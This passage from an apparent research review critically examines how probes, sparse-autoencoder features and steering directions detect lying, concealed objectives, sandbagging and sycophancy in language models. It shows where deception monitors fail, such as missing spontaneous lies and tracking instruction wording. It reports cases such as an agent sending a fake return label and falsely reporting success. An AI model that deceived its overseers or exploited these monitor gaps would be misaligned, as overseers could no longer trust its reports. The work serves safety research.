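Even with these pairs, the probe may detect only that the inserted "Yes" conflicts with what the model now considers true, without detecting any trace of the earlier switch. The deceptive reply usually argues for a wrong answer, and a capable model could recognize the bad argument and infer that it would have answered differently without the key. From Qwen3.5-9B upward, the model's relative probabilities of answering "No" or "Yes" to the follow-up also separated the cases almost perfectly.

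A researcher could test this on questions that the model answers wrongly all ten times. If the key then gives the correct option and the model adopts it, the visible answer is right, but "Yes" is still false. The selection rule allows such questions because it requires only that the model answer consistently. A high score on these questions would be harder to attribute to errors in the visible argument.

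The experiment is also limited as evidence about the model's own lying, because the researchers inserted the false "Yes" after the model answered the multiple-choice question. They could instead let the model answer the follow-up freely and keep the replies in which it chooses "Yes."

### Instructions to lie that the model disobeys

Comparing cases where a model obeys an instruction with cases where it disobeys avoids the need for inserted replies. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B, which judges whether statements such as "A group of lions is called a pride" are true. A system prompt asks for either honest or false answers. Sometimes the model tells the truth despite an instruction to lie, which the researchers call a failed lie.

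The honest–lie direction was the difference between the average activations when the model obeyed an instruction to be honest and when it obeyed an instruction to lie. Along this direction, failed lies stayed close to successful ones, even though the model had answered truthfully. Along a second direction, the difference between successful and failed lies, the failed lies grouped with honest answers. The three kinds of trial began to separate at around layer 9.

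The algebra for mixed directions explains what this implies. Let i be the vector that an instruction to lie adds and b the vector that lying itself adds. Pointed from honesty toward lying, the first direction is i + b, because both differ between the two sets. If i and b are perpendicular, the scores relative to an honest answer are

successful lie: |i|² + |b|²

failed lie: |i|²

If i is twice as long as b, a failed lie gets 80% of a successful lie's score. The closer the two scores are, the less the direction depends on whether the model lies.

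Yang and colleagues conclude that the honest–lie direction reflects the deceptive context regardless of the outcome, meaning that it tracks the task the model was given more than the act of lying. In a control with a similar result, Jayabahu instructed the model to be honest or deceptive, then inserted replies that did not give the secret bit and so could not be lies about it. Probes trained on the instructions could still tell the two conditions apart.

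Such probes also failed to rank actual lying consistently. When Jayabahu compared obedient and disobedient replies under a deceptive instruction, only two of the five held-out phrasings produced at least 25 replies of each kind. The AUROCs for those two phrasings were 0.607 and 0.080.

These results do not rule out a representation of intent, because a model might prepare to lie and then fail. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* also supports its intent interpretation with the finding that the factual content of the training data explained only 2.5% of the variation in probe performance. But a direction that represents instructions would be equally unaffected by whether the facts concerned science or history.

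A better test would keep the words of the instruction but remove the task. For example, the prompt could quote an order to lie and ask the model to correct the order's grammar, or give the order and then cancel it. If the score stayed high, the direction would depend on the order's wording. If the score fell, the direction would more plausibly depend on the active task or intention.

The direction between successful and failed lies seems closer to a behavior feature, but it is also confounded. A failed lie is a true answer, so the direction may track whether the answer is true. The lying instructions also vary, and some may fail more often than others. In a separate analysis of the lying task, the failures came from only 6 system prompts and the successes from 150. If the data used to find the direction had the same imbalance, the direction could partly represent the wording of those few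 prompts.

A classifier that used scores on these two directions and a true–false direction across layers distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 77% on system prompts it had not seen. The method therefore generalizes beyond particular phrasings, although the drop suggests that phrasing still matters. Pairing successful and failed lies under the same system prompt would control for this.

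Yang's team also compared the true–false direction under honest and lying instructions. The two directions were nearly parallel in early layers, but in later layers the one under lying instructions rotated until it pointed almost the opposite way. This resembles the reversed truth probes in Jayabahu's secret-bit game.

The same rotation appeared in a task with no deception, in which the model had to say whether a plant was on the left or right from the viewpoint of someone across the table. Rotation here is the largest drop in cosine similarity between the first and second halves of the layers, where 2 is a complete reversal. It averaged 1.45 for lying and 1.40 for the spatial task. Rotation therefore seems to accompany tasks that require the model to transform an answer, whether or not they involve deception.

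For instructed sycophancy, the average drop was 1.16, which the researchers count as another case of rotation. Their significance test gives little support for that, because shuffling the true and false labels often produced a drop at least as large (p = 0.63).

### Concealing a bias and admitting it

Another comparison uses a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers trained to exploit biases in a reward model, the program that scores its replies during training, and to hide that it does so. An independent researcher took 3,573 pairs of replies to the same prompts, one concealing this objective and the other confessing it, and compared their SAE features at layer 50.

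When the researcher averaged activations over the reply alone, 43 of the 65,536 features differed significantly. The significance threshold was strict (0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076) because testing so many features produces some differences by chance. The effect disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation.

Averaging over the prompt tokens probably contributed to this, because the prompt and its activations are the same in both conversations. If a 100-token reply follows a 900-token prompt, averaging over all 1,000 tokens shrinks the difference between the replies' mean activations to a tenth of its size.

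The choice of statistical test may also have hidden a small difference. The researcher describes paired tests, but the published code uses a test for independent samples. A paired test compares the two replies to each prompt, so most of the variation between prompts cancels, whereas a test for independent samples treats that variation as noise. The failure to find an effect is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the conversation contains no trace of concealment.

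The code also gives the model each reply without the question before it, so the model is reading text that conceals something rather than answering a question. This makes the experiment closer to a test of reading concealment than of concealing.

The replies also differ in wording. Among the features with a higher average activation on concealing replies, one was most active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model," and another on praise for a question followed by a change of subject. Evasive replies often contain both, so these features could track evasive wording rather than concealment itself.

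To separate the effects of wording and training, the researcher ran the same replies through the original Llama model, which had no secret objective. The praise feature differed between the paired replies by 0.040 in the trained model and 0.020 in the original, so about half of the difference was present before that training. Another feature differed by 0.017 in the trained model and by almost nothing in the original, which wording alone can't explain because the text was identical. However, the pairs came from preference data in which the concealing reply was the preferred one, so this feature may respond to text that the model learned to favor.

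Comparing a confession with a concealing reply is like comparing the honest essay with the false mileage, because the confession is honest text about hiding something, while the reply hides it without mentioning it. A feature for the general concept could be equally active on both, so a search for differences would miss it. The 43 features are therefore poor candidates for the claimed shared representation, even if some of them track concealment.

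### The same feeling with a different subject

The last kind of pair keeps a speaker's state fixed and changes what the speaker talks about. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 continuously represents a character's emotion, even when the emotion is irrelevant to the character's next words. They trained one probe to identify 15 emotions in five kinds of dialogues and stories. Each began with a passage describing what the character felt.

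| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 0.713 |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 0.760 |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 0.386 |
| Writes a story with a different emotion | 0.760 |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 0.826 |

Random guessing would have an accuracy of 0.067, so the probe seems to track the character's own emotion in every case. But it was more accurate when the character discussed someone else's emotion than when the character expressed their own, which is odd for a probe of what a character feels.

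The difference in accuracy may come from how the researchers made the dialogues. In four of the conditions, a model was given the emotion and wrote the opening passage and the character's words together, so the wording could contain traces of the emotion. For neutral topics, the researchers used existing dialogues without emotional content and generated only the opening passage, so the character's words could not depend on the assigned emotion. Accuracy for neutral topics was 0.386, roughly half as high as in the other conditions. Even that accuracy may come from the opening passage, which names the emotion and remains in the model's context.

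The researchers distrusted the probe because its scores on ordinary documents were very low, and the passages where it was most active had little recognizable emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Holding out 10% of those dialogues as a test set could not reveal this, because the test set had the same quirks. The directions from stories had better support, since steering with them affected flattery, blackmail, the model's stated preferences, and how often it cheated on coding tasks.

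The researchers got a more interpretable result when they analyzed the dialogues with hidden emotions separately. They paired each of the 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion and wrote 100 dialogues for each pair. Averaging over the displayed emotions should have left a direction for what the character secretly felt.

The direction for hidden anger was active when people denied being angry in situations where they might be, and it had little similarity to the anger direction from stories. Steering with the direction for hidden desperation made a character whose marriage was failing insist, "I'm not desperate." The researchers renamed these "emotion deflection" directions because they seemed to represent the way people talk when they hide an emotion, rather than the hidden emotion itself.

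A direction found using models that deny having a secret could have the same problem. To check, a researcher would need to include models that give the same denial truthfully because they have no secret.

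## Testing the direction on lies that never mention lying

A direction can do well on held-out examples and still depend on quirks of its dataset, as the probe for characters' emotions apparently did. A transfer test can reveal this. The researcher finds a direction using one set of texts, then measures its scores on texts of a different kind without adjusting it.

Lies about ordinary subjects are the most useful new texts for testing the shared-representation claim. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe one in *AgentDecept*. They asked AI agents to return a cabinet bought on Amazon and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. Nobody asked the agent to lie, and its report is only about a label,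 so this lie should leave a topic feature inactive, as the false mileage should.

The other half of the test uses honest text about lying, such as the essay on mileage fraud. A feature that tracks only the act of lying should stay inactive on this text, while a shared representation should score high in both halves. Researchers usually test only on lies, and the prompts for those lies often mention deception.

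### Features labeled "deception" in a game of hidden roles

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested features already labeled as related to deception. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players secretly belong to a liberal or a fascist team. Each model received an invented record of the game up to the sixth round. The model is the fascist leader, and the other players are demanding to know its team. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. A law in the game forbids lying, but the next president can pardon the liar.

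All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, so the result shows that these models can be induced to lie but doesn't establish how often they do. Removing the political theme made little difference, since all six models that played a version with snails and slugs also lied.

To see which features were active, the researchers used GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Features labeled "deception and betrayal," "deception and manipulation," "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. They were also inactive on selected examples from the insider-trading scenario by Scheurer and colleagues. Only a feature labeled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. (The researchers also steered Llama with deception features, which did not stop the lies.)

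These results are a problem for anyone who wants to build a monitor by searching feature labels for "deception." They are weaker evidence against a shared representation. The game's record includes a law against lying, so a feature for the topic of deception should have been active somewhere in it. If the labeled features were inactive even there, they may not track deception in general. The secrecy feature is hard to interpret because every player has a secret role, so it might be just as active when a liberal truthfully says "I am a liberal." Giving the model that role and the same line would test this.

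One reply to the study is that the labels are unreliable. A label summarizes the passages that activate a feature most, so "misinformation in news contexts" may be accurate for news and useless for a party game. Researchers can avoid this problem by ignoring labels and selecting the features that are most active on lies in one scenario, compared with matched honest replies, then testing them in another.

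Another reply is that features without a suitable label may carry the behavior. A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues offers some support for this. They gave Llama 149 insider-trading prompts and compared replies that made the trade with refusals, and feature activity clearly separated the two groups. But for the smaller of their two SAEs, the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data," "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns." Replies that place an order contain quantities and order codes that refusals lack, so features could separate the groups without representing deception. The replies were also grouped by whether they made the illegal trade, which is different from lying about it.

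Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) provide better support in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-2-27B and on 131,072 SAE features computed from them. For each of four deception datasets, they trained the probes on one half and tested them on the other. The two kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.03 of each other on every dataset, so the SAE had preserved almost everything that a probe could use to separate lies from honest replies. Some of that information may concern the subject or style of the replies.

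### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

Many later deception probes build on work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. In 2025, they trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two datasets. In Instructed-Pairs, the system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, and the researchers insert the same true fact as the reply in both cases. The probe skips the last five tokens of the reply, so it might read "The blue whale is the" without the ending that shows whether the statement is true. In Roleplaying, the model plays characters who have a reason to lie, such as an athlete hiding an ankle injury from a coach.

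The test scenarios included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). According to Jayabahu, the AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. Shared subject matter can hardly explain how a probe trained on facts about whales detects lies about stock trades. But Goldowsky-Dill's team acknowledged that the scores partly reflect whether a scenario is related to deception, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* notes that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

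Jayabahu's formula for how often two labels agree also applies to designs that use the same statements under both prompts. If a share f of the statements is false, the labels "told to deceive" and "said something false" agree on

½ [(1 − f) + f] = ½

of the examples, whatever f is. The training labels therefore say nothing about whether a reply is true, and the question of intent or instruction remains open.

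A test set built like the training data can't show whether a probe detects lies that never mention lying. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* describes five probes trained on Instructed-Pairs and tested on two other datasets. In AI Liar, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples differ only in their system prompts, and four of the five probes had AUROCs above 0.95. In Roleplaying, the content of the reply makes it deceptive, and the best AUROC was 0.706. Apollo's probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.964 on Roleplaying, and the paper suggests that model size may explain the gap.

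Even on the large Llama model, though, Apollo's probes falsely flagged sarcasm and rehearsed lines, as described earlier. Gupta and colleagues also had the model answer as a medieval peasant. These replies were honest, since their false statements came from the character's limited knowledge. The deception probe trained on Roleplaying flagged 96% of them as deceptive, while the one trained on Instructed-Pairs flagged 4%.

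### Intent or the wording of an instruction

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* bases its claim that deception probes detect intent on the finding that system prompts affected the probes' performance much more than other factors did. On Gemma 2 9B, the prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the facts used as replies, 2.7% for the layer and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0% and the facts 4.5%. One of the training sets contained no facts, only the tokens that mark turns in a chat.

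Another possible explanation is that the probes detect the instruction to deceive, and the data behind the 70.6% figure can't rule this out. The researchers tested 50 examples from each of three datasets, and in at least two of them the prompts for deceptive replies explicitly ask the model to lie or to convince the user of something it doesn't believe. A probe that recognized such requests would do well. The default probe's AUROC was 0.374 on lies about known facts from MASK, where the prompts pressure the model instead of asking it to lie.

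The study included seven pairs of control prompts about behaviors other than deception, such as joking, role-play, ignorance and hallucination. Across the test data, probes trained on these pairs gave similar scores to one another and formed a separate cluster from the deception probes. The researchers regard this as validation. It is evidence that the deception probes don't respond to just any unusual instruction, but prompts about jokes also use different words from prompts about lies, so we would also expect separate clusters if the probes detected only wording.

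The control pairs for jokes, role-play and hallucination could support a stronger test, because a model may say false things under those prompts without trying to mislead anyone. The researcher would check whether the deception probes stay inactive on such replies. If they did, they would at least not be detecting falsehood or play-acting. To separate intent from wording, the researcher would also need the quoted or canceled orders suggested earlier, and prompts that request deception without using words like "lie."

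Some of the study's 16 deception prompts come close to the latter. The "pressure dishonesty" prompt tells the model to give the more favorable or convenient answer "even if it's not accurate." On the MASK dataset, the probe for this prompt had an AUROC of 0.697, compared with 0.374 for the default probe. A probe that recognized only words such as "dishonest" could not have gained from that prompt. The researchers picked the best of the 16 probes after seeing the results, but when they repeatedly chose a probe using half of this dataset, they chose the same one in 9 of 10 random splits.

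The improvement still doesn't establish intent. A MASK scenario also gives the model a reason to give a convenient answer, so the probe may be detecting that situation whether or not the model lies. The same problem affects another of the study's tests, which used newly worded prompts for each of the 16 types of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three for 8 of the 16 types and beat the default probe for 12. Since the deceptive replies again followed requests to deceive, a probe that detected the request in any wording could have produced these results.

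In Jayabahu's control with inserted replies, where there was no lie to detect, probes still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000. When Jayabahu tested probes on new games and new wordings together, the AUROCs fell to between 0.66 and 0.95, depending on the layer. Part of what the probes learned may therefore have been specific to the wording, although the probes in this test also had fewer training examples.

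A detector can also be tested on lies that a model tells without any instruction to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested one on responses from two Llama models, including some responses generated with an added instruction to deceive. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but at the threshold used in practice, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one.

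A combined figure would hide this failure, because only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses from the smaller model were spontaneous. If the detector caught every instructed lie and 9% of the spontaneous ones, it would catch

(2,708 + 24) / 2,979 ≈ 92%

of all the lies. The researchers don't see the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle. A comparison with equally subtle instructed lies would show whether the detector depends on the instruction.

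### Choosing the negative examples

A detector's reported performance depends on the honest texts in the test as well as the lies. In the earlier example, the direction t + b scores 0 on the true mileage, 4 on the false mileage, 25 on the honest essay about fraud and 29 on the false denial. If a researcher uses true mileages as the only honest texts and sets the threshold at 3, the monitor catches both kinds of lie and raises no false alarms in the test, but it would flag every honest essay about fraud. Raising the threshold to 26 stops it from flagging the essays, but it then misses the false mileage.

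The AUROC changes in the same way. With equal numbers of the two kinds of lie, it is 1 when the negatives are true mileages and 0.5 when they are honest essays.

Researchers often set thresholds on ordinary conversations. *Did you lie?*, for example, uses a threshold that flagged 1% of replies from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. That rate estimates how often a monitor would interrupt routine use, but not how often it would wrongly flag fiction or honest answers in situations that invite a lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the default probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model prompted to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company, even if that meant downplaying information. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

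Zhang and colleagues gave agents everyday tasks in simulated apps and added pressures such as corrupted files or notices from someone in authority. A judge model compared each agent's reports with the record of its actions. The researchers trained a probe to detect falsification, meaning explicit claims that the record contradicts, and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini agents, 37 of which the judge had found to contain falsification. They report results for two sets of negatives. With the other 295 runs as negatives, the AUROC was 0.979. The researchers also set thresholds on neutral turns, with weaker results.

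| False-alarm rate on neutral turns | Runs with falsification caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

These false-alarm rates apply to single turns, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently, a 2% rate per turn would mean that

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

of honest runs had at least one.

The AUROC implies a much lower figure for the runs in this test. An AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of the negative runs scored higher than a run with falsification. Every negative run above the 2% threshold scored higher than the 43% of falsified runs that the probe missed. So at most 0.021 / 0.43, or about 5%, of the negative runs scored above the threshold. Either the false alarms clustered in a few runs, or the neutral turns were harder to tell from deception than the negative runs were. Anyone planning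 to use the probe would need to know which, and would have to measure false alarms on honest text about deception separately.

Zhang's team also trained the probe on a different model from the one that deceived. They ran the Gemini transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and used GLM's activations. The high AUROC is evidence that these activations distinguish another model's false reports from honest ones, but it doesn't show what happens inside a model that writes false reports.

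The best negatives are honest responses that resemble the lies in every other way. For the agent that sent a fake return label, a good match is the agent that faced the same unreadable file and admitted it couldn't read it. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar match for seven models with hidden goals. Each model could lie when asked about its own goal and truthfully deny having any of the other six. The lies and the truthful answers were all denials, so a probe could not separate them by recognizing a denial. Within each model, the lies and truthful answers still concern different goals. But the other models can honestly deny the goal that one model lies about, so a direction that tracked a particular goal would fail when applied to all seven.

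A dataset described by von Klinski and colleagues controls for the prompt in another way. The system prompt supplies a piece of information, and the reply either repeats or contradicts it, so the prompt alone does not indicate whether the reply is honest.

### From one kind of lie to another

Some probes transfer well to new settings. In *Rift* (2026), a probe transferred between lies told in role-play and in a bluffing game, and between families of models, although controls for prompt length gave mixed results across families. Transfer was clearest between languages. A probe trained only on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the prompts were equally long.

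This is strong evidence that the probe does not rely on English vocabulary. It is weaker evidence that the probe has found a representation of lying, because translation preserves the subject and any instructions. The bluffing game includes an instruction to make the user believe something false, so a probe that detects requests to mislead could also transfer to it.

Transfer was much less reliable when Moustafa and colleagues varied the reason for lying. They trained probes mainly on direct lies with little context and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies by open models. The table gives AUROCs for a linear probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The last column is for a probe trained on one half of a dataset and tested on the other, using the deeper layer's activations after a follow-up question about deception.

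| Kind of lie | Shallow layer | Deeper layer | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false claim, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The denials about gender come from models trained to know the user's gender and keep it secret. These denials are close to a pure test of lies that never mention lying. The transferred probe did little better than guessing at either layer, even though the activations contained enough information for a perfect score. That information may include differences other than honesty, since the probe in the last column could use anything that separated the two groups.

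On the hazardous knowledge dataset, the transferred probe ranked most pairs of honest and deceptive replies backward. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of dangerous knowledge. A simpler explanation may be that the probe associates sinister content with deception. The honest reply admits to knowing something dangerous, and the lie sounds like an ordinary, harmless assistant that can't help, so such a probe would rank them backward even if the model's representation of lying were not reversed. Comparing the lies with truthful denials from a model that really lacks the knowledge would help decide between the explanations.

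Adding more kinds of lies to the training data did not solve the problem. The researchers compared training sets that added fabrications, omissions, exaggerations, all three or none. At the deeper layer, fabrications worked best for the instructed lies, omissions worked best for both datasets with harmful contexts, and adding nothing worked best for gender. The full mixture was never the best. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports a similar pattern across ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689 for the default probe, 0.721 for the best single alternative and 0.797 for the best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results.

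A probe can fail to transfer between two kinds of lie even if the model represents them partly in the same way, because the probe may have mixed the shared pattern with others that apply only to the training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this possibility on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on the Roleplaying dataset and applied it to three others. They then split the training activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched the first 100 for a small set that would transfer better.

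| Test dataset | Original probe | Probe on the best components found |
|---|---|---|
| Lying in a report about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 |

On the third dataset, in which the model answers a question about its insider trading, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left less room for improvement. Between 7 and 14 components were enough for each dataset. The search chose the components using labeled examples from the test datasets, so the scores show what is possible with those labels, not how well a researcher could do on an unfamiliar kind of lie. But the probe's weights came only from role-play, so something that separates honest from deceptive role-play also separates honest from deceptive trading reports, and the original probe had failed to isolate it.

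To choose components without test labels, the researchers had a language model read the training examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. The components the original probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the role-play scenarios.

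Only five components appeared in the best sets for more than one dataset. This is weak evidence that the datasets share little, because a single direction can be spread over many components and different selections can approximate it. A more direct test would be to build a probe from the components chosen for trading reports and apply it to sandbagging without choosing new components.

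## Steering: a change of behavior or of wording

A direction can separate lies from honest replies on every test set and still have no effect on what the model writes. Researchers therefore steer the model by adding the direction to its activations and checking whether it starts to lie or flatter. A positive result establishes only that adding the direction at that strength changes the output in a way that is scored as lying or flattery. Researchers often conclude that the direction represents lying or flattery, but the experiment does not establish this.

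If a researcher adds a supposed deception direction to the car dealer's chatbot, the chatbot might give a buyer a false mileage. It might also lecture the buyer about odometer fraud, play a crooked salesman, or begin its replies with "To be perfectly honest." A judge model looking for deception could give any of these a high score, but only the false mileage would conflict with the dealer's records.

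### How a direction promotes words

After its last layer, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Leaving out a rescaling step, a token's logit is u · h, where h is the final activation and u is a vector specific to that token. Adding α times a direction v to the activation gives

u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

The direction therefore raises the logit of every token whose vector points partly the same way, whatever the conversation is about. If it raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 more than that of "No," the odds of "Yes" over "No" increase by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A direction added in an earlier layer passes through more computation first, but part of it may still affect the logits in this way.

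Promoting a few words can also change what the model does next. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of steering sycophancy in the open model OLMo 3. They measured how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user objected.

One direction came from pairs of replies containing only an answer letter. Another came from pairs in which each reply also included a phrase, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" when the model gave in and "I disagree" when it held firm. The direction from the longer replies steered best. Depending on the strength and sign of the steering, the model changed from 0% to 90% of its answers, and its text stayed more coherent than with the other directions. A random direction lowered the share of changed answers only to 43%.

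Steering with the direction changed the model's answers, but it may have done so by making an apology likely. A model that has just written "You're right, I apologize" will rarely go on to repeat its original answer. A more favorable reading is that the added phrases made it easier to isolate giving in, because a bare letter gives little evidence of why the model chose it. To test between these readings, a researcher could steer the model while forcing it to reply with only a letter. Inserting the apology without steering would show how many answers the phrase changes by itself.

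Fel and colleagues also had a language model describe the tokens on which each direction was most active. The descriptions related to agreement or taking a stance only for the direction from the longer replies, and only in the first eight layers. In those layers, the direction responded to the opening words of the replies it was trained on. Most of the other descriptions were about formatting and the boundaries between pieces of text.

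Another experiment links sycophancy to a direction without adding anything to the activations while the model writes. The researchers trained OLMo 3 on preference data that normally makes it more sycophantic, but penalized it for basing its preferences on a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept the other benefits of training. In the most fully documented run, the direction came from the model's own replies, but it also separated apologetic from firm stock phrases with an AUROC of 0.981. The penalty may therefore have worked partly by discouraging the model from learning to apologize.

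### Steering sycophancy with emotion

A direction can steer sycophancy even if it was found without examples of sycophancy. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 27 emotions from the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. They then fitted a valence axis (unpleasant to pleasant) and an arousal axis (calm to excited) to these directions. On questions about politics that include the user's opinion, Llama-3.1-8B sided with the user 78% of the time. Steering toward calm lowered this to 61%, and steering toward excitement raised it to 84%. On two other sets of questions, steering toward calm lowered the rate from 97% to 84% and from 69% to 65%.

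Steering toward excitement also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. On one benchmark, refusals fell from 86.5% to 59.5% at a moderate strength. They fell to about 5% at the highest strength, but 29% to 71% of the text at that strength was abnormal, depending on the benchmark and the direction of steering. Sun and colleagues explain these effects by the words that the axes promote. In Llama, "I can't" appeared in 77.1% of refusals and in none of the compliant replies, which often began with "Here" or "Yes." Steering toward excitement shifted probability from the refusal words to the compliance words.

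To test whether refusal depends on such words, the researchers saved the logits of 21 typical tokens at the start of each reply and reused those values at every later step. They did the same with 21 random tokens.

| Share of harmful requests refused | No steering | Steering toward calm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal generation | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| Random tokens frozen | 86.5% | 90.0% |
| Typical tokens frozen | 26.0% | 44.0% |

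The researchers conclude that both refusal and the effect of steering collapse when the typical tokens are frozen. Their evidence is stronger for refusal than for steering. Steering raised refusals by only 3.5 points in normal generation, where they were already near their maximum, but by 18 points with the typical tokens frozen. Some of those 18 points may still depend on these tokens, because steering could have changed their logits before the researchers saved them.

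The test is also rather crude. Most refusals begin with "I," so that token has a high logit at the start, and keeping it high at every later step probably disrupts the sentence. Random tokens start with low logits, so freezing them would not cause the same disruption. Other evidence suggests that words are only part of the explanation. The vectors of refusal and compliance tokens differed about three times as much in valence as in arousal, yet arousal controlled refusal more consistently. The researchers froze tokens only for refusal, so their claim that words also explain the effect on sycophancy is an inference.

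The same study shows why researchers should steer in both directions. Adding a known refusal direction lowered sycophancy on the political questions from 77.6% to 57.0%, but subtracting it also lowered sycophancy, to 66.4%. At least one of these effects must therefore have a cause other than refusal opposing sycophancy inside the model, which adding the direction alone would not have revealed.

### Steering only the prompt or only the reply

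*Don't Blame The Preferences* reports more thorough controls. The researchers computed sycophancy directions for three open models from 450 multiple-choice questions. In each question, a user describes their background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two answers, often "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree." Each model's direction is the average activation at the letter matching the user's opinion minus the average at the other letter. The matching answer was A in exactly half of the questions, so the direction should not just encode a preference for one letter.

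The researchers first steered the models on 20 open-ended prompts. In one, a user plans to propose during the vows at a friend's wedding and asks the model to agree that this is romantic. A judge model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. As a control, the researchers added three random directions at the same strength.

| Average sycophancy score | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
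|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| Sycophancy direction added | 49.5 | 34.5 | 48.5 |
| Sycophancy direction subtracted | 16.8 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Random directions added (average) | 27.0 | 23.7 | 22.5 |

On SmolLM3 and Tülu, adding the sycophancy direction had a much larger effect than adding random ones. The result for OLMo is less convincing because one random direction lowered its score by 6.2 points, almost as much as subtracting the sycophancy direction did (7.2 points). The comparison with random directions shows that not just any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. But the sycophancy direction could still work just by making sycophantic-sounding words more likely, which a random direction is unlikely to do.

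In all 20 prompts, the user asks for agreement, so a direction that only made the model say "yes" would raise the score. The multiple-choice questions can detect this because the answer that matches the user's opinion is sometimes "Disagree." On 300 new questions, SmolLM3 gave the sycophantic answer an average probability of 0.832 without steering. This fell to 0.645 when the researchers added the direction and to 0.566 when they subtracted it.

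The explanation is that adding the direction pushed SmolLM3 toward A on every type of question, raising the log-odds of A over B by an average of 3.53. To see why this lowers the average, suppose that every question starts at 0.832, which is a log-odds of 1.60. The sycophantic answer is A in half of the questions and B in the other half:

- when it is A, the log-odds become 1.60 + 3.53 = 5.13, a probability of 0.99
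- when it is B, they become 1.60 − 3.53 = −1.93, a probability of 0.13

The average is 0.56. Subtracting the direction pushes the model toward B and lowers the average in the same way. A large effect on the answers can therefore be almost unrelated to the user's opinion.

The researchers then reversed the order of the options, which separates a preference for a letter from a preference for what it stands for. Let g be the push toward the option that originally came first, which was "Agree" in 200 of the 300 questions, and let l be the push toward the letter A. In the original order both favor A, and in the reversed order they oppose each other. The average pushes toward A were 3.53 and −1.41, so

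g + l = 3.53

−g + l = −1.41

These give g = 2.47 and l = 1.06. Most of the push on SmolLM3 depended on the content of the option, as it would if the direction promoted agreeing in general, and some of it depended on the letter. The pushes on the other two models were smaller and less consistent. The random directions barely pushed SmolLM3 toward either letter.

Finally, the researchers steered only the prompt or only the assistant's turn. The table gives the average probability of the sycophantic answer when they subtracted the direction and when they added it.

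| Tokens steered | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.832 | 0.802 | 0.787 |
| All | 0.566 / 0.645 | 0.655 / 0.690 | 0.593 / 0.760 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 / 0.653 | 0.619 / 0.714 | 0.652 / 0.747 |
| Assistant's turn only | 0.815 / 0.839 | 0.797 / 0.792 | 0.719 / 0.809 |

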